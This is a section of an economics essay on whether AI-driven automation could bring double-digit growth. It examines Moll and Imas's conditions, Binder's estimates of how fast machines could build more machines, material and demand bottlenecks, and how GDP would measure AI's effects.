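Even if AI could do every task and no law prevented it, the economy would still need machines to do the work, materials to build them and buyers for the output. Moll and Imas doubt that all five of their conditions for double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years will hold at once. Their baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, but they call the uncertainty around it enormous and say they are not making a forecast.

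That baseline would require faster growth than it seems to, because growth would rise gradually. If growth climbed steadily from 2 percent a year, it would have to pass 7 percent by the end of those 15 years for output to double.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

| Condition | What could break it | Is it necessary for growth above 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | Slow adoption, or work machines can't do | Not for a year or two, but yes for decades |
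| Continued high spending on what machines produce | Messy jobs, goods people want from people, scarce physical inputs | Yes |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Lost wages reduce spending | Yes |
| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Large, repeated attacks | Only very large losses would matter |
| AI automates research, so technology improves explosively | Ideas remain hard to find | No |

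The last column is a judgement based on the models in earlier sections. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, growth passes 15 percent while AI does less than a third of all work, and faster research contributes almost nothing to that growth. An AK economy also grows quickly without new ideas if machine workers are cheap.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route that doesn't depend on automated research. In its model, machines can do more tasks as data accumulate, and data and capital each make the other more useful. Either alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date. This can happen even if people and machines are poor substitutes for each other at any given moment, because the range of tasks machines can do keeps expanding.

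Cyberattacks would have to be enormous and recur every year to substantially limit growth. In an AK model, attacks that destroy part of the capital stock every year act like extra depreciation. Cutting growth from 15 to 10 percent would require destroying 5 percent of all capital annually, or $3.5 trillion a year for the American capital stock of 2019. A single attack on that scale would do severe damage that year but would not lower growth afterwards.

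The number of necessary conditions matters because the argument multiplies their probabilities. If each condition had a 60 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold 8 percent of the time, but a given three would hold 22 percent of the time. The conditions are also not independent, since AI able to automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. The list is therefore a good guide to what might go wrong, but it makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. If we assume full automation, the open questions are whether physical inputs and demand would limit growth.

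### How fast machines could build more machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the physical limit from US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others. Steel mills need electricity and machinery, machinery makers need steel, and both need buildings. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses tables for 398 industries to calculate how fast all of them could expand together if the economy reinvested everything it produced. For an economy with a single industry, the calculation would be:

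growth = (output − inputs used up − capital worn out) / capital needed

For example, suppose a dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents of capital, uses up 50 cents of other goods and wears out 5 cents of the capital. That leaves 45 cents to invest in new capital, so the economy can grow by at most 45/80, or about 56 percent a year.

Binder assumes today's production methods, with robots and computers in place of workers. The table shows how long output takes to double as he adds each obstacle.

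| Obstacles included so far | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install capital | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row corresponds to growth of 26 or 38 percent a year. The first figure is below the threshold for explosive growth and the second is above it. Consumption slows the economy more than all the physical obstacles combined.

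Binder expects machines to be cheap enough that the cost of replacing workers has little effect on growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though, and a $300,000 robot would take 14 months to pay for itself. If robots and computing both cost ten times Binder's main estimates, output takes 2.1 years to double at today's hours instead of 1.2.

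Machines would pay for themselves within a few weeks only while they are scarce enough to earn human wages. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would pay for itself in under three weeks. But renting out such a server today brings in about $140,000 a year, so covering its cost takes three years, even before electricity and other expenses. Competition would push the price of machine labour towards what the machines cost to run and replace. The doubling times are a better guide to growth because they depend on how much capital it takes to make more capital.

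### Starting from today's factories

In an economy growing at its maximum rate, construction would produce about 20 percent of output instead of today's 5, and machinery 17 percent instead of 1. In the second part of the series, Binder models the transition from today's economy to this one, holding consumption at its current level. He uses energy output to track the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

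Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep their current hours and 2.4 years if they run day and night. The next doubling takes less than two years. The number of robots grows from almost zero to more than 20 million in about four years.

Construction delays and consumption would slow early growth. Suppose plants run day and night. If new capital takes six months to become productive and the economy saves half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, an average growth rate of 17 percent a year. With a one-year delay and a 30 percent saving rate, it takes 6.7 years, or 11 percent a year. If plants keep their current operating hours, the same delays could hold early growth below 10 percent a year.

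If full automation arrived after about 2037, even the 4.3-year doubling would finish after Moll and Imas's 15-year forecast window closes in 2041. Their forecast could therefore be correct even if Binder's physical estimates were exactly right.

Binder acknowledges that his results assume full automation, and that slow-growth forecasts may be right if it never happens. The analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, according to a comment introducing the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder.

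### Chips, metals, oil and land

Advanced chips are the most serious omission. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that even a huge increase in spending might not expand chipmaking quickly, because the industry is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that his tables could hide a chip shortage within a larger industry.

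The severity of the shortage would depend on how much computing it takes to replace a person. If one server could do the work of 130 people, replacing 180 million workers, slightly more than the American labour force, would take about 11 million chips and $590 billion of servers and data centres. These figures rest on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If a worker needed 100 times as much computing, the cost would be $59 trillion, nearly as much as the US capital stock in 2019. Better software would reduce this cost over time, but the need for so much computing could delay explosive growth by years.

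Growth could be faster than models predict if AI relieves a bottleneck that has slowed growth all along but that forecasters have overlooked. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, discusses such bottlenecks, including the difficulty of dividing a research project among many people.

Most metals are a smaller problem than chips. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Miners have used up the best copper deposits, and the average ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, which would require roughly three times as much mining capital per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the energy needed to extract copper rises by a factor of 100 or more. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, with somewhat larger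 cables and motors. Dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures, is harder to replace. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths.

Oil would run short much sooner. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Producers could switch to other energy sources, but growth would be slower. In the calculation with plants running day and night, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years with fossil fuels to 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

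The supply of land is fixed, so land could cap output in the same way as a task that still needs people. If land takes 5 percent of spending and σ is 0.5, the weak-link formula puts the ceiling at 20 times today's output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that ceiling in a little over four years, but one growing by 10 percent a year would take about 31 years. Fixed inputs are therefore a good reason to doubt that output could double every year for decades, but they give little reason to doubt 10 percent growth before 2041.

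### The demand bottleneck

Binder's calculation assumes a planner decides what the economy builds, so nobody has to find customers. In reality, firms need customers, most of whom now live on wages. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that this reliance on wage earners' spending could stop automation before the technology reaches its limits.

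The bank's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the model to compare four scenarios, including one with a demand bottleneck. In the model, automation moves income from worker households, which spend most of each extra dollar, to owner households, which save more of it. Investment rises as a share of output and consumption falls. Firms expect a shrinking market for what AI produces, so they may decide that automating the next task isn't worth the cost. Productivity then stalls even though machines could do more.

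Suppose, for example, that workers spend 95 percent of their income on consumption and owners spend 30 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, the two groups together consume 69 percent of output. If automation cuts the workers' share to 20 percent, they consume only 43 percent, and all output sells only if firms buy the other 57 percent for investment.

But consumer spending can rise even as its share of output falls, if output grows enough. In this example, consumers buy as much as before once output has risen by 60 percent, which takes five years at 10 percent growth. If workers received nothing, owners alone would consume as much as everyone does today once output was 2.3 times as high. Weak demand is therefore most likely to limit growth early on, when wages have fallen but output has not yet risen much. It could last if owners spent a shrinking share of their income as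 they grew richer, or if firms expected weak sales and so never made the investments that would have raised output.

### Whether investment and owners' spending can replace wages

The usual reply is that every dollar of income from production goes to someone. If workers no longer get it, owners do, and they can spend it on consumer goods or on new machines.

Ownership is so concentrated that consumption alone might not create enough demand to sustain growth. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues cite figures of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, once it is built into the value of assets, raises consumption by about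 1.6 cents. That dollar is share value rather than yearly income, so if the shares earn 5 cents a year, their owners spend about a third of what they earn.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) works out how much of their savings from automation owners would have to spend to make up for lost wages:

required share = worker spending lost / cost saved by automating

Suppose a machine replaces a worker who earned $100 and spent $90 of it, and the worker finds other work that pays $30. The worker's spending falls by $63, to $27. If the machine costs $10, the firm saves $90, and its owners would have to spend 70 percent of that to make up the loss. If the machine costs $40, the firm saves $60, and the owners could not make up the loss even by spending all of it. Lost demand is therefore a bigger problem when machines are only slightly cheaper than people. This calculation leaves out investment, which could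 fill much of the gap.

In this model, competition pushes firms to automate too much, because each firm keeps the savings from its own automation but all firms share the resulting loss of customers. In the BIS model, firms automate too little because they foresee that loss. Economists who agree that automation could weaken demand therefore disagree about whether weaker demand would slow automation.

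Investment can replace far more lost spending than owners' consumption can, at least for a while. A reader of Binder's post asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that owners could keep ordering factories, and that countries in an arms race might never run out of things to build. Ordinary needs would also take time to satisfy. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people can buy those goods only if they have an income.

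Central banks could help bring about this investment. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds that automation may cause a slump if lost wages reduce demand, but that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. Investment sustains the boom at first, and workers' consumption rises later because higher output more than makes up for their smaller share of it. Imas concludes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that lost demand would shrink the economy only under extreme assumptions, though worker displacement could keep growth near the low end of forecasts.

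Governments could also tax owners and give the money to people who would spend it. This would reduce saving, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines the opposite danger to the one in the BIS paper, that income from machines might not provide enough saving to pay for further automation once wages shrink. In Binder's results, saving less appears to slow early growth only slightly. Without construction delays, saving at most half of output instead of everything above today's consumption lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 to 2.6 years, because the industries that build machines can't absorb much more money. Weak demand could cause a serious slump, but a government willing to redistribute income could prevent it from becoming a lasting limit on growth.

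### What GDP would record

Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits. Suppose a small country spends $1,000 million a year, including $100 million on legal advice at $200 an hour. AI cuts the price to $2 an hour, and people use ten times as much advice, so spending on it falls to $10 million. The rest of the economy stays the same, and the displaced lawyers produce nothing else. Growth after inflation depends on how statisticians treat the new advice.

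| How statisticians treat AI advice | Recorded change in GDP |
|---|---|
| Same service, valued at the old price | +90% |
| Same service, valued at prices updated continuously as they fall | +10% |
| Same service, valued at the new price | +1% |
| A different product from a lawyer's advice | −9% |

American statisticians update prices every year, so they would record a rise of about 10 percent if the price fell gradually and they recognised the two services as equivalent. The rise should be much smaller than the tenfold increase in advice, because people value the extra hours far less than the ones they used to pay $200 for. Recording the 9 percent fall, however, would be a mistake. GDP also leaves out most of the value of services that AI companies give away. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation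 in history may barely show up in statistics.

Binder avoids the problem by forecasting physical output instead of GDP, so his numbers are not directly comparable with Moll and Imas's. If half of all spending went to services that only people provide, and the amount of those services stayed the same, doubling the output of everything else would raise GDP by about 41 percent. If those services made up 90 percent of spending, GDP would rise by only 7 percent, so Moll and Imas could win their bet even in a year when factories doubled their output.

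But factories could hardly keep doubling their output every year in such an economy, because most of what they made would have to go into new factories, power stations and robots, which GDP counts as investment. GDP could leave out much of the benefit of cheap legal advice or free tutoring, but an industrial explosion would probably show up in it.
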